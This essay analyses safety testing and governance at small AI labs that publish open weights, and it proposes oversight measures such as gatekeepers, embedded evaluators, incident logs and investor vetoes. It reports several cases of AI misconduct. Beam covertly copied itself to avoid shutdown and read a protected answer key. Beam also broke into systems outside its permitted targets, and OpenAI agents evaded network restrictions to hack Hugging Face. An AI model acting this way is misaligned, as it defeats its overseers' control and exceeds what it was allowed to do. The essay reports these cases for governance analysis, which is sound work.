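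For Reflection's next test, an outside provider recruited 20 people with no scientific education. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, without laboratory access. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans against a list of 14 elements. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but these averages depend on three people, because nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Of the two Kimi users who scored points, one got 56 and the other must have got about 10. The only Beam user who scored points got about 4.

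The company concluded that neither model offers novices material help. It also acknowledged that the result is not statistically significant, and the sample is too small to support even the weaker claim. Suppose that a model gave none of ten participants any useful help. The highest true success rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

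which gives p ≈ 0.26. A model that substantially helped a quarter of novices could pass such a trial. The trial had no group that worked with a search engine alone either, so it could compare the two models but could not measure how much either of them helped. And if Beam refused many of the participants' requests, its low score partly reflects safeguards that an attacker could train away. Reflection treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several, which is about the weight it can bear.

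Refusal rates depend heavily on who wrote the test. On Reflection's own test suite, Beam declined or redirected 83.3% of harmful requests about biological weapons. On SecureBio's set of high-risk biological requests, it refused 64.6%. That was the second-highest rate among the 13 models, most of which refused barely a third, but Beam still answered more than one dangerous request in three. Both figures can be correct because the two sets contain different prompts, but an outsider who saw only Reflection's figure would think Beam was safer than SecureBio's result suggests.

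### Beam's attempts to copy itself

The most surprising behaviour appeared in the tests for loss of control. Another AI model acted as auditor and placed Beam in 16 simulated work situations, 20 times each. Each situation gave Beam an ordinary task and an opportunity to weaken some control over itself, without prompting it to do so. The auditor graded every transcript from 1 to 10, and Reflection counted a 7 or more as a clear violation. Reflection excluded some runs, such as those in which Beam had recognised the test.

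Beam never resisted a shutdown or interfered with oversight of its actions. In about a tenth of the runs on tampering with evaluations, it read a protected answer key, though only after working out the answers itself. Across the three scenarios on unauthorised persistence, it committed violations in about 30% of runs, all of them in one scenario. In that scenario, Beam learned that its operators would permanently shut it down before it could finish a job. It began copying itself to an outside workspace, without telling anyone, so that a copy could complete the work. In its written reasoning, Beam typically acknowledged that this was against the rules.

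The average over three scenarios understates how often Beam did this in one of them. If Reflection kept a similar number of runs from each scenario, Beam must have done it in around nine out of ten runs of that one. The Open Safety Framework lists unauthorised persistence and self-replication among the behaviours that could make a model "Critical" if its operators could no longer control it. Reflection chose "Limited" because Beam was acting to finish its task and showed no sign of trying to preserve itself, and because the overall rates were low.

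That reading is defensible because the tools were simulated, and some rival models behaved well only because they did not notice that the shutdown would interrupt their work. But an escape is still a concern when its purpose is to finish a spreadsheet, and someone without a stake in the launch might have asked for another round of training first. The public can argue about this decision because Reflection published the details. Thinking Machines reported only that it had tested Inkling for deception and sabotage and found it well below frontier capabilities.

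Some of Reflection's testing was still under way when it released Beam's weights. Beam is running a vending business in the cafeteria of the company's New York office, in a trial with the testing firm Andon Labs. The trial should show whether Beam seeks money or influence beyond what the business needs. Trials in real laboratories are at an early stage and are meant for more capable models. Reflection can use the results to improve later models and warn people about Beam, but they come too late to affect Beam's release.

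### Hacking tests and a rival's figures

The security firm Irregular supplied 50 hacking challenges that require a model to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden code. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the 21 medium ones and the second-highest number of the hard ones, but failed the single expert challenge. Reflection ran the tests with general-purpose software that it had not tuned for hacking. Attackers would have good reason to build better software, which Reflection expects would raise the score.

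Two other companies, Gray Swan and Irregular, each tested Beam. Gray Swan tested its resistance to manipulation, including through instructions hidden in material the model reads. Reflection reported that the relevant outside evaluations supported its ratings for biological and chemical weapons.

The comparison with other models also gives outsiders figures on Inkling's dangerous abilities, which Thinking Machines left out of the model's card. Inkling came second of the 13 models in practical virology, with 55.5%, and succeeded in every attempt at designing DNA fragments. It declined or redirected 63.5% of requests about biological weapons, 20 percentage points less than Beam. When a simulated user pressed the models to carry out harmful actions with tools, Inkling complied in 37% of cases and Beam in 14.5%.

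These results mostly fit the claim that Inkling is in line with other open models. Reflection is a competitor, and some of the figures come from its own test suite, so the comparisons of refusals warrant some caution. The virology and DNA tests, however, come from SecureBio, and anyone with the weights can repeat them where the questions are available. Rivals can check one another this way only after a release, and the figures for Inkling came out more than three months after its weights.

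### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training to try to make it less dangerous before releasing it on 23 October. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous model. The score still rose by 48 points, from 33% to 81%, despite a genuine attempt to hold the model back. Without the removal, it would have risen by 57.5 points.

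The likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general skill with code and computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is particularly strong in this area, and Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to improve it. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines suggests that removing training data should work better for biology, where much dangerous knowledge consists of specific protocols and findings that a model has to read somewhere. It cites early research in which filtering out such documents lowered scores on harmful tasks and left other abilities intact. The company says the effectiveness of this approach is an open question, since a model that reasons well enough might work out what it never read.

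Reflection reports that it excluded exploit collections, malware code and similar material from Beam's training. Its general filters for the first stage of training removed duplicates, pornography and personal data, but it deferred filters for specific harms to future models. The lack of those filters may be one reason Beam contains so much information about pathogens, although many other models contain nearly as much.

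Moonshot kept the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro private for 12 days before publishing them on 4 November. A buyer or a thief with some hacking data can now try to restore what the company took out.

### What the "no added risk" standard permits

Before publishing their weights, Thinking Machines and Reflection both asked, in essence, whether the release would add material risk to what existing open models already pose. This is a reasonable question for one release by a company some way behind the leaders. Someone who wants help with a virus can already download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Withholding Inkling would hardly slow that person down, and it would deprive researchers and small businesses of a model they can inspect and adapt. Thinking Machines adds that defenders already have to cope with models at least as capable.

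The trouble starts when company after company applies the standard. Let B be the level of dangerous ability in the strongest open model, and m the largest increase that a company still considers immaterial. A new model with ability A passes if

A ≤ B + m

Once the company publishes the new model's weights, that model may set the level B for the next company. B never falls, because nobody can withdraw the older weights. After n releases that each add the full margin m, open models have reached B + n × m, and every company could truthfully report that it had added nothing material. Beam's one extra correct answer in 300 on the pathogen test is plainly immaterial, but twenty such steps would add more than six percentage points.

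Thinking Machines judged Inkling against open models such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. Reflection then judged Beam against those models and Inkling, and the next lab to release an open model can add Beam to the comparison.

Even if every careful company allowed no increase in risk over existing models, a less cautious one could raise the baseline for everyone, so the standard offers the least protection just after a company has taken the biggest risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher than its predecessor on Moonshot's hacking test. Another lab could now publish a model that scores 80% on that test and correctly say that it adds nothing, although in September the same model might have been far more capable than any that the public could download.

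A company also has to choose which models to compare its own with. Beam outperformed all the Western open models on Irregular's hacking challenges but fell short of the best open models overall, so it would have counted as an advance only against Western models. The wider comparison makes more sense, since attackers can download Chinese models too, but it lets the most permissive developer anywhere set the standard for an American company.

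At the same level of ability, a model is more dangerous if more people can run it. In compressed form, Inkling needs at least four of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Inkling-Small needs one. Thinking Machines considers a finding that a model does not advance dangerous abilities to be "important but not sufficient". It says it also weighed whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its ease of customisation or its accessibility made harm easier, but it published no measure of any of these.

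A fixed limit would stop the drift, but a ban on releasing models that beat human experts on the pathogen test would have ruled out all 13 models in Reflection's comparison. The test may overstate what people can do with the knowledge it measures, or open models may have passed a sensible limit some time ago. A more modest fix would be to compare each new model with the open models of a year earlier, so that companies have to explain the total change over that period.

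The standard therefore works for Inkling, which Thinking Machines described as not the strongest model available, but it barely addresses a model that is the strongest. The company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company describes as a high-level framework, does not specify which findings should pause a release. The company promises more detailed rules with stop conditions.

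### Inkling 2 Small

Inkling 2 Small was the first test of this promise. Thinking Machines launched the model but withheld its weights until outside safety testing was complete. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) shows that it scored 46% on a test of automated office work and 25% on a hard coding test, while Inkling-Small scored 5% on each. The reassuring results from July could not be assumed to hold for a model this different.

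Thinking Machines said it was following the staged approach described in its essay. A company can first offer a model to selected users, then open it to the public while monitoring use, and publish the weights last. Tinker falls between ordinary online access and open weights. Customers can alter the model, so they can do more harm than they could through a chat window, but the company can watch for misuse and cut off their access.

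Among these releases, Inkling 2 Small is the clearest case of a company waiting for an outside test before taking an irreversible step, which was releasing the weights. Only that step depended on the test. The public had already used early versions, and Tinker customers could train the model while the testers were still working. The company also scheduled the release of the weights for the following week before it had all the results, which left time to finish a few reports but hardly enough to retrain the model if one of them was bad.

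It is unclear whether the company released the weights on schedule. If it delayed the release because of the findings, that would be the first public sign that a test had held back a model at one of these labs. An on-time release would be consistent with a clean result, but also with the company having already decided to release the model regardless of the findings.

Two weeks later Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini with open weights from the first day. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model runs its middle layers three times for every token, so that it can do more of its reasoning internally and write less of it down. That could make its reasoning harder to follow, and the company published a study of whether people can still monitor it. A weaker model that fits on a laptop may well need less caution than Inkling 2 Small, but it is also the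 one that most people can run unmonitored.

### Who decided

Thinking Machines wrote that "we concluded" Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, and Reflection wrote that "we" rate each of Beam's risks as Limited. Neither company identified a person, committee or board vote behind these conclusions. A safety team may have had the authority to refuse a release, or a founder may have read a summary and approved it. Murati can reportedly outvote the rest of the board at Thinking Machines, so the other directors could at most have objected, and nobody outside the company knows whether they saw the results.

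Many of the choices are made before the final approval and look technical. Reflection trained one version of Beam for ability and another for safety, then merged them. Reinforcement learning made the safety version refuse harmful requests 8.3% more often and answer harmless ones 10.5% less often than before. Merging the two versions reversed about half of the first change and most of the second. Somebody decided that this was the right balance between safety and usefulness. An independent director could ask about that decision without knowing how the training works.

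All these accounts come from the companies themselves and end in a release. No small lab has described a model that failed its tests and stayed private. Perhaps none has failed, but a company that cancels a model's release has no reason to publish a model card for it, so failures would be hard to see from outside. Three companies and six models over five months are too few to show how often testing changes a decision, or whether founder-controlled labs test less than others. Moonshot's removal of hacking material and the delay to Inkling 2 Small's weights show that a small lab can make some sacrifice for safety when its leaders want to.

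### SSI's silence

SSI does not appear to have released a model since the rumours of August. Outsiders have no model card, test results or safety framework to help them judge what it has built.

Not releasing a model, as SSI has chosen, is in one respect safer than anything the other labs did. Outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot access, and SSI can still change any of its plans. But a lab that releases nothing also has nothing to describe to customers, who along with rival developers are the main readers of model cards, so it lacks the usual occasion for publishing safety tests.

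Some dangers arise before a model is released. A thief could steal the weights, or the model could misbehave while only the company's own staff use it. Reflection found that Beam would copy itself out of a system to finish a job, which is a danger even before release. If an SSI model did the same in the company's own tests, its roughly fifty employees might know, but outsiders could find out only if one of them told someone.

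## Safety checks a small team can run or buy

Even without an independent board, a company of about fifty people, such as SSI, can write rules for testing and release, let a named person refuse a release, hire external evaluators, and monitor how its own staff use a new model. It can also log incidents and let employees report concerns to someone outside the chain of command. These safety checks cost little compared with training a model, but founders who create a check can usually remove it.

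### A written safety framework

A small company can base its safety framework on a free template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, instead of writing one from scratch. A company that uses the template defines levels of risk by what its models can do, lists the protections each level requires and estimates when its models will reach the higher levels. It also decides in advance which points in development trigger a quick round of tests and which trigger a full one.

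Labs that publish weights can draw on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. It takes the measures in an existing framework that assume the developer can still restrict, monitor or withdraw a model, and adapts them for open weights. It recommends setting the limits on dangerous abilities lower for open models, because a company that sells only online access has later safeguards that may limit the harm from a mistake.

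One employee could probably write a first version of a safety framework in a few weeks. Following it takes much more work, since METR's template requires testers to make a serious effort to draw out a model's full abilities. Founders can weaken a framework by wording it vaguely, or by rewriting it when a limit becomes inconvenient.

Both problems are common at larger companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a research organisation. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with a quotation and a reason. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, one of the smaller companies, last with 8%. The "best of all" column in the table shows what a company would score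 if it matched the best framework on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Best of all | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |
| Overall | 54% | 18% |

Governance includes decision-making, audits and board oversight. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, while Cohere, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks didn't make clear who could veto a decision, and they used phrases like "may consider" for significant steps such as a pause. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without explaining why.

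Governance is also the area a small lab could improve most easily. Making someone responsible for risk or arranging an audit requires no new science, and other companies have already published wording to copy. An internal audit department would be excessive at a company of fifty people, but an outside firm could do the audits.

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company may behave better or worse than its score. They date from December 2025, before any of the six releases by small labs. None of the four small labs has a rating. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve published policies, including one from Magic, a small coding startup, but none from Thinking Machines, SSI, Reflection or Moonshot. Magic's policy shows that a small company can write one, and Reflection has since written its own.

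### Someone who can refuse a release

Reflection AI advertised for a safety lead on 13 January 2026 in *Member of Technical Staff* (2026). The company wanted the lead to confirm that every release met its risk thresholds and to serve as a "critical gatekeeper for our open weight releases".

In a later advertisement, written after Beam came out, Reflection AI dropped the word "gatekeeper". The new employee would still check each model against the thresholds before release, but as one of eleven areas of work. The others included safety training, building filters, writing the company's policies, leading attacks on its models and doing original research. Reflection AI also advertised for a *Research Program Manager* to connect safety tests to release decisions, which it called "0-to-1 work", meaning that little of this existed yet. It sought a *Manager of Risk & Trust Operations* to turn risk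 policies into daily practice.

The advertisements show what Reflection wanted to build. They don't show whether it filled the jobs, or whether anyone has ever refused a release.

A gatekeeper costs one senior salary and delays the release when they say no. A founder can get around the check by overruling the gatekeeper, dismissing them or giving the decision to someone else. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on how OpenAI makes safety decisions, argues that whoever can overrule a decision is really the one making it. It recommends giving several groups a veto each, so that any one of them can stop a risky release. A small lab could require signatures from both the founder and the safety lead. The founder could still dismiss the safety lead, but would then have to explain to staff, and perhaps to customers, why someone new had signed.

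Reflection offers stock options to everyone who joins, so its gatekeeper would gain from a successful launch. A lab could weaken that incentive by paying its gatekeeper more in cash and less in stock.

A veto is also of little use to someone who lacks the time or information to exercise it. OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release through its safety committee, but the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) warned in September that the nonprofit may not have enough staff or access to oversee the company. At a lab of fifty people, one person with eleven areas of work could easily lack the time or information too.

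### How an external evaluation works

A lab usually chooses its external evaluator, agrees with it on what to test, and pays for the work. The payment gives the evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, so a testing firm with one large client would fail.

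Reflection's arrangement with Gray Swan shows how hard it is to keep testing a model separate from helping to train it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection commissioned Gray Swan to attack Beam before release. Reflection had also used Gray Swan's data to train Beam to resist attacks. That training probably made Beam safer, but the data and the test may have had the same gaps, so a different attacker might have found more weaknesses.

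Next, the lab decides which version of the model the evaluator can use. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outsiders early checkpoints (versions saved before training is complete), a practice that began with GPT-4. Early access leaves time to fix problems, but the results may not hold for the finished model. Reflection's outside testers tested both earlier versions and the final one. If the lab plans to publish the weights, an evaluator should also be able to train the model to stop refusing requests and then test what it can do.

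The time allowed can change the result. Gray Swan's attacking software made up to 200 attempts at each harmful task. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^n

which is about 10% for 10 attempts and 87% for 200. A lab that allows only a short test may therefore get a reassuring result from a weak safeguard. Gray Swan's attacks on Beam rarely worked, yet outside biology and chemistry a persistent search still found a way through in most scenarios.

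After testing, the evaluator writes up its findings and the lab reviews them. OpenAI, for example, checks outside reports for accuracy and confidential information before publication. Reflection published summaries of its evaluators' work in its own report, including Irregular's conclusion that Beam did not materially change the threat from hackers. With summaries like these, readers have to trust the lab unless the evaluator can also publish its own account.

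A lab can normally release a model even if the evaluator thinks it is too dangerous. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) observes that at most labs an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. A lab can also limit what evaluators see. In a letter to Altman on 9 September 2026, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected to reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing after its AI agents evaded safeguards and hacked Hugging Face.

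A contract could give the evaluator more power. In it, the lab could promise to keep the weights private until a fixed number of days after the evaluator delivers its report, and to let the evaluator publish a short statement if it and the lab disagree. Thinking Machines said it would release Inkling 2 Small's weights only after outside tests, but it set that condition itself and apparently remained free to drop it.

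Reflection is the only small lab to have published how much outside testing it bought. It used 1,000 hours of testing by Handshake and 500 by Mercor, together somewhat less than one full-time employee works in a year. Reflection gave no prices, but at an assumed $150 an hour the testing would cost $225,000, roughly what it pays SpaceX for one hour of computing. Specialists in weapons or hacking may charge several times as much, but a small lab could still afford them.

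### Employee-level access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much deeper form of evaluation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal, which would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

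Anthropic began working with six people from METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings. However, Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

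On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised because it does not provide employee-level access.

Gyges doubts that even Anthropic's version is a real check, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors act with a regulator's authority. Gyges is right that METR has no power to stop Anthropic. METR's access is still valuable, because it can learn of a problem before a release and tell the public.

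A small lab could match most of this. At a company of fifty, one or two evaluators would probably be enough, since six would be one for every eight employees and there would be far fewer teams and projects to follow than at Anthropic. Each evaluator would need a desk, a laptop and accounts on the company's systems.

Finding the right people would be harder. If METR is short of staff for Anthropic alone, a lab with weaker models may have to wait. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, so a lab can't hire just any outsider and expect a useful result. The other obstacle is secrecy, since an evaluator embedded at SSI would soon understand research that the company has kept from almost everyone. Strict confidentiality terms could protect SSI's methods while letting the evaluator publish conclusions about risk. Even part-time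 access in the weeks before each release would give outsiders more than they have now.

### Monitoring internal use

A new model can cause harm while only the company's own staff and software use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

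After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and eventually found four cases in which its models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. A small team reading samples by hand would almost certainly miss events this rare. If each case appeared in a single record, someone who read 1,000 random records would have less than a 3% chance of seeing any of them.

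Another AI model therefore has to read the records first and pass suspicious ones to a person. At a small lab, one or two engineers could build this system and check its alerts. It mainly requires their time and the computing power to run the second model, which may miss the same things as the model it monitors.

Reflection already monitors its training runs closely for technical faults. Two people are on call at all times, in 24-hour shifts, and receive alerts when a job fails or its measurements suddenly change. A four-week run requires 56 shifts, slightly more than one per employee at a company of fifty. The people on call could also receive safety alerts, for example about a model's attempt to leave a restricted environment.

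A founder can defeat monitoring by exempting a favoured project or turning off record-keeping. Staff would probably notice, but outsiders would not unless an evaluator could see whether the monitoring system was running.

### An incident log

During Beam's training, the person on call entered every failure and restart in a shared logbook, with the time and what they did about it. Later shifts could search it for earlier fixes. A safety log could work the same way, recording harm as well as near misses, such as a model trying to use a password nobody gave it.

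OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has staff detect an incident, judge its urgency, investigate it, limit the damage, and report it outside the company where necessary. To keep an incident log, a small lab needs only a few minutes for each entry and someone to review the log every week. It may not have a good place to send outside reports, though. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

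The easiest way for a founder to undermine the log is to call a serious incident minor. If the software blocks deletions and sends a copy to an outside evaluator, a later reader can at least see what staff wrote at the time.

### A channel outside the chain of command

An employee who disagrees with a safety judgement needs someone to tell other than whoever made it. A large company might have a compliance department for this. A company of fifty could use an outside lawyer, an evaluator with access to its systems, or an independent director, if it has one. The recipient needs authority to request documents, and the company needs to promise that nobody will punish the employee. The law may strengthen that promise. The main expense is a fee for the recipient's time, and most months there may be nothing to do.

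Reflection's advice for people who build with Beam includes an email address for reporting misuse, safety concerns and security problems. The messages go to the company, so an employee worried about a founder's decision would need a different address.

Anonymity is difficult in a company this small. If only four people saw a test result, the founder can guess who reported it. The founder can also replace the person who receives complaints or ignore their recommendations. It would help if that person could take unresolved complaints to the external evaluator, who may be able to publish something about them.

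### Three questions for Reflection

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short public test for any company that builds, funds or uses frontier AI. They ask who inside the organisation can say no, who is accountable for saying yes, who outside checks the decision, and what those outsiders can do if they disagree. They also ask what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything can meet the last condition by saying so. The authors think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge.

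Reflection is a good test case because it has published more about safety than the other small labs. But it has not said who approved Beam's release, and the technical report lists about 230 contributors alphabetically, without their roles. Reflection does make one person, the "rev captain", responsible for the technical side of a training launch. The rev captain tracks changes, checks that everything is ready and starts the job. Reflection could just as easily name a person responsible for the safety of a release.

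Reflection names its outside evaluators, describes many of their methods and gives some unflattering results. In one Gray Swan exercise, Beam could complete the task only by breaking into systems outside its permitted targets, and it did so in four of five attempts. Reflection does not explain what an evaluator could have done if it had opposed the release.

The question about speed is harder for any lab to answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. Reflection reports that reinforcement learning took four weeks and that its internal testers made more than 2,000 attacks over 96 hours, but it doesn't report the total time spent on safety checks. It also used AI models to attack Beam and grade the results, which makes checking faster but leaves people with more machine judgements to verify. Reflection previewed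 Beam on 5 October and released the weights eleven days later, as Marshall reported, so outsiders had little time to object.

By this standard, Reflection answers half of the question about outsiders and very little of the other two. It published its documents before the test or soon after it, so it may never have tried to pass. Most larger labs would probably do badly too. The paper is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that companies that answer its questions make safer decisions. But the answers would fit on one page and reveal no trade secrets. Reflection could say, for example, that nobody there can overrule the founders on a release, if that is the case.

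### Does everyone at a small company see everything?

A founder might argue that fifty people in one office don't need any of these checks, because they hear about bad test results over lunch and anyone can walk over to the founder's desk. This argument has some merit. At OpenAI, months passed between the first warning and a proper understanding of it. In a smaller company, the engineer who saw the strange traffic might have sat next to the person who could explain it.

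Employees who see a problem may still be unable to stop a release. On a Toyota production line, any worker can halt the whole factory by pulling a cord, and Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that nobody may punish them for it. A small lab's employees have no such protection by default. They often own stock options, may owe their jobs to the founder, and may not want to hold up fifty colleagues. Most of them also lack the training to judge a virology test, so the company relies on the one or two people who can.

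Those people can leave. A third of Thinking Machines' staff had reportedly gone by November 2026. If each of two safety employees had the same one-in-three chance of leaving, the chance of losing at least one would be

1 − (2/3)^2 = 5/9

or about 56%, and the chance of losing both would be 11%. The second figure is probably too low, since colleagues often leave together, as two of the company's co-founders did when they returned to OpenAI. Larger labs are looking for the same skills and can offer more colleagues to work with.

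Safety staff may also resign because the company ignored them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that the labs were racing toward self-improving systems. Anthropic still had a large staff to continue its safety work, but at a lab with two safety employees, one resignation in protest would remove half of the people able to check the next model.

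A lab can prepare for this by training a second person to run every important test and by giving its external evaluator a copy of the procedures. It could also promise not to publish weights while the gatekeeper's job is vacant. The founders would then have a reason to fill the job quickly, and a gatekeeper might be able to delay a release by resigning.

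## What investors can demand

Founders can drop a safety rule they adopted on their own, but if they promised it to an investor, they need the investor's consent. Small labs often raise very large amounts of money, so investors have regular chances to ask for such promises.

### From term sheet to closing

A funding round begins with a term sheet, a few pages that set out the share price and the investor's main rights. Most of it is not legally binding, but lawyers base the later contracts on it, so an investor who wants a safety condition should raise it at this stage. The investor then examines the company, which is called due diligence. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gornall et al., 2019) reports a survey of almost 900 venture capitalists, whose deals took 83 days to close on average and involved 118 hours of due diligence. In that time, an investor could read a lab's test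 results and incident log and hire a specialist to question its safety staff. At the closing, the parties sign the final contracts and the investor pays.

An investor can ask for a safety term at several of these points. The last column of the table shows how much each term can constrain a founder who wins every board vote, as Mira Murati reportedly does at Thinking Machines.

| Term | Possible safety use | If the founder wins every board vote |
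|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | Read test results before investing | Works, because the founder still wants the money |
| Board seat | See board papers, question the founder, record objections | Brings information but no power to block |
| Board observer | Attend meetings without a vote | Brings similar information, unless the company excludes the observer |
| Information rights | Receive evaluators' reports and prompt notice of serious incidents | Work, because the company owes the information by contract |
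| Protective provision | Veto the publication of weights above a stated risk limit | Works, because investors vote on it separately |
| Staged money | Pay the second part only after an outside evaluation | Works for as long as the company needs the second part |
| Side letter | Give one investor any of these contractual rights privately | Works, but outsiders may never hear of it |

Investors' information rights usually cover accounts and budgets. A lab could add evaluators' reports with almost no extra work. But investors normally promise to keep this information confidential, and directors have a duty to the company to do the same. An investor who learned of a danger could argue with the founder or refuse to invest again, but usually could not warn the public.

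A protective provision gives investors more power because the company needs their consent before it takes certain actions. The consent must come from a class of shares that the investors hold, so the founders can't override it with their supervoting shares. These actions usually include selling the company, changing its charter and issuing shares that rank ahead of the investors' own, but not releasing a model. The veto also normally belongs to a majority of the class, so a safety-minded fund with a tenth of the shares would have to persuade other holders to join it.

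### A veto by contract

A single investor can get its own veto through a contract with the company. Until 2024 it was unclear how far Delaware law allowed this, because the state's corporation statute puts the board in charge of a company's business. Large stockholders often used such contracts to keep control of a company's decisions after their share of the votes had shrunk (Hiatt 2025). In February 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down parts of one such contract between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder. The legislature responded by adding section 122(18) to the statute, which has allowed these contracts since 1 August 2024.

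The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* allows a company to promise a current or prospective stockholder not to take a particular action, or to take it only if a named person or body agrees. The board decides what the company must receive in return, and an agreement to invest can be enough. The act lists directors and stockholders only as examples of who may hold this veto, so an outside evaluator could probably hold one too, as long as the contract is with a stockholder.

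A contract with an investor binds the company no matter how its directors later vote. If a founder used a board majority to approve a release that the contract forbids, the investor could ask a court to stop it. Damages afterwards would be a poor remedy, since the investor might have made money from the release and nobody can recall the weights. The investor therefore needs a right to notice well before any release and a term that allows it to seek a court order.

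Founders who control both the board and the stockholder vote might still be able to avoid a promise made under section 122(18). Such a promise is unenforceable where it contradicts the charter, and these founders can normally amend the charter. An investor can prevent this by demanding a veto over charter amendments.

According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the judge in the Moelis case thought that a company could arguably write such limits into the terms of its preferred shares instead, the class that venture investors usually hold. Those terms are in the charter, and anyone can buy a copy of it, whereas a contract can stay private. In *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery again found many terms of a stockholder agreement invalid, but noted that the new section could change the outcome for some of them.

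Whichever route the parties choose, the investor can also waive the veto. People whom a release might harm have no say in that.

### A sample condition

Suppose an investor commits $500 million to a lab that is about to train a new model. In plain words, a safety condition might read:

1. The investor pays $200 million at closing. It pays the other $300 million once an external evaluator has tested the lab's next major model and delivered a report.
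2. The investor and the company choose the evaluator together before training starts. The company pays the fee in advance, whatever the evaluator finds.
3. The evaluator receives the final version of the model at least 30 working days before any release, and may train it to stop refusing requests.
4. The evaluator sends the same report to the company, the investor and every director on the same day.
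5. The company will not publish the model's weights until 14 days after the report. If the model exceeds a risk limit in the attached list, the company needs written consent from both the evaluator and the investor.
6. The waiting period and the risk limits apply even if the company gives up the $300 million.
7. If the investor and the company change or waive any of these terms, the company announces it within five days.

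The second payment, of $300 million, is due once the evaluation is finished, whatever the result. If payment required a good result, the company would have a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. The result instead affects the publication of the weights. The sixth term stops a lab with other willing investors from giving up the money to skip the test. Reflection could probably raise $300 million elsewhere, although it is a serious sum, enough to cover about two months of its chip lease with SpaceX.

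A testing condition like this can govern a model's release but not its training run, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. An investor could, however, withhold some of the funding for the run until an evaluator had tested the lab's previous model and checked its security.

Staged payment would be familiar to the lawyers. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a law firm's account of recent AI deals, describes first financings that combine two rounds in one, with a higher share price for the second agreed in advance. Founders also negotiate dates on which they may sell some of their own shares, and an investor could also attach a safety condition to those sales. In biotechnology, investors commonly release money as a drug passes its trials. Healthcare investors are also much less willing than information technology investors to give up board control. In the survey by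 Gornall and his colleagues, the two groups scored −43 and −8 respectively on a scale from −100 (not at all flexible) to 100 (extremely flexible).

### How closely investors watch

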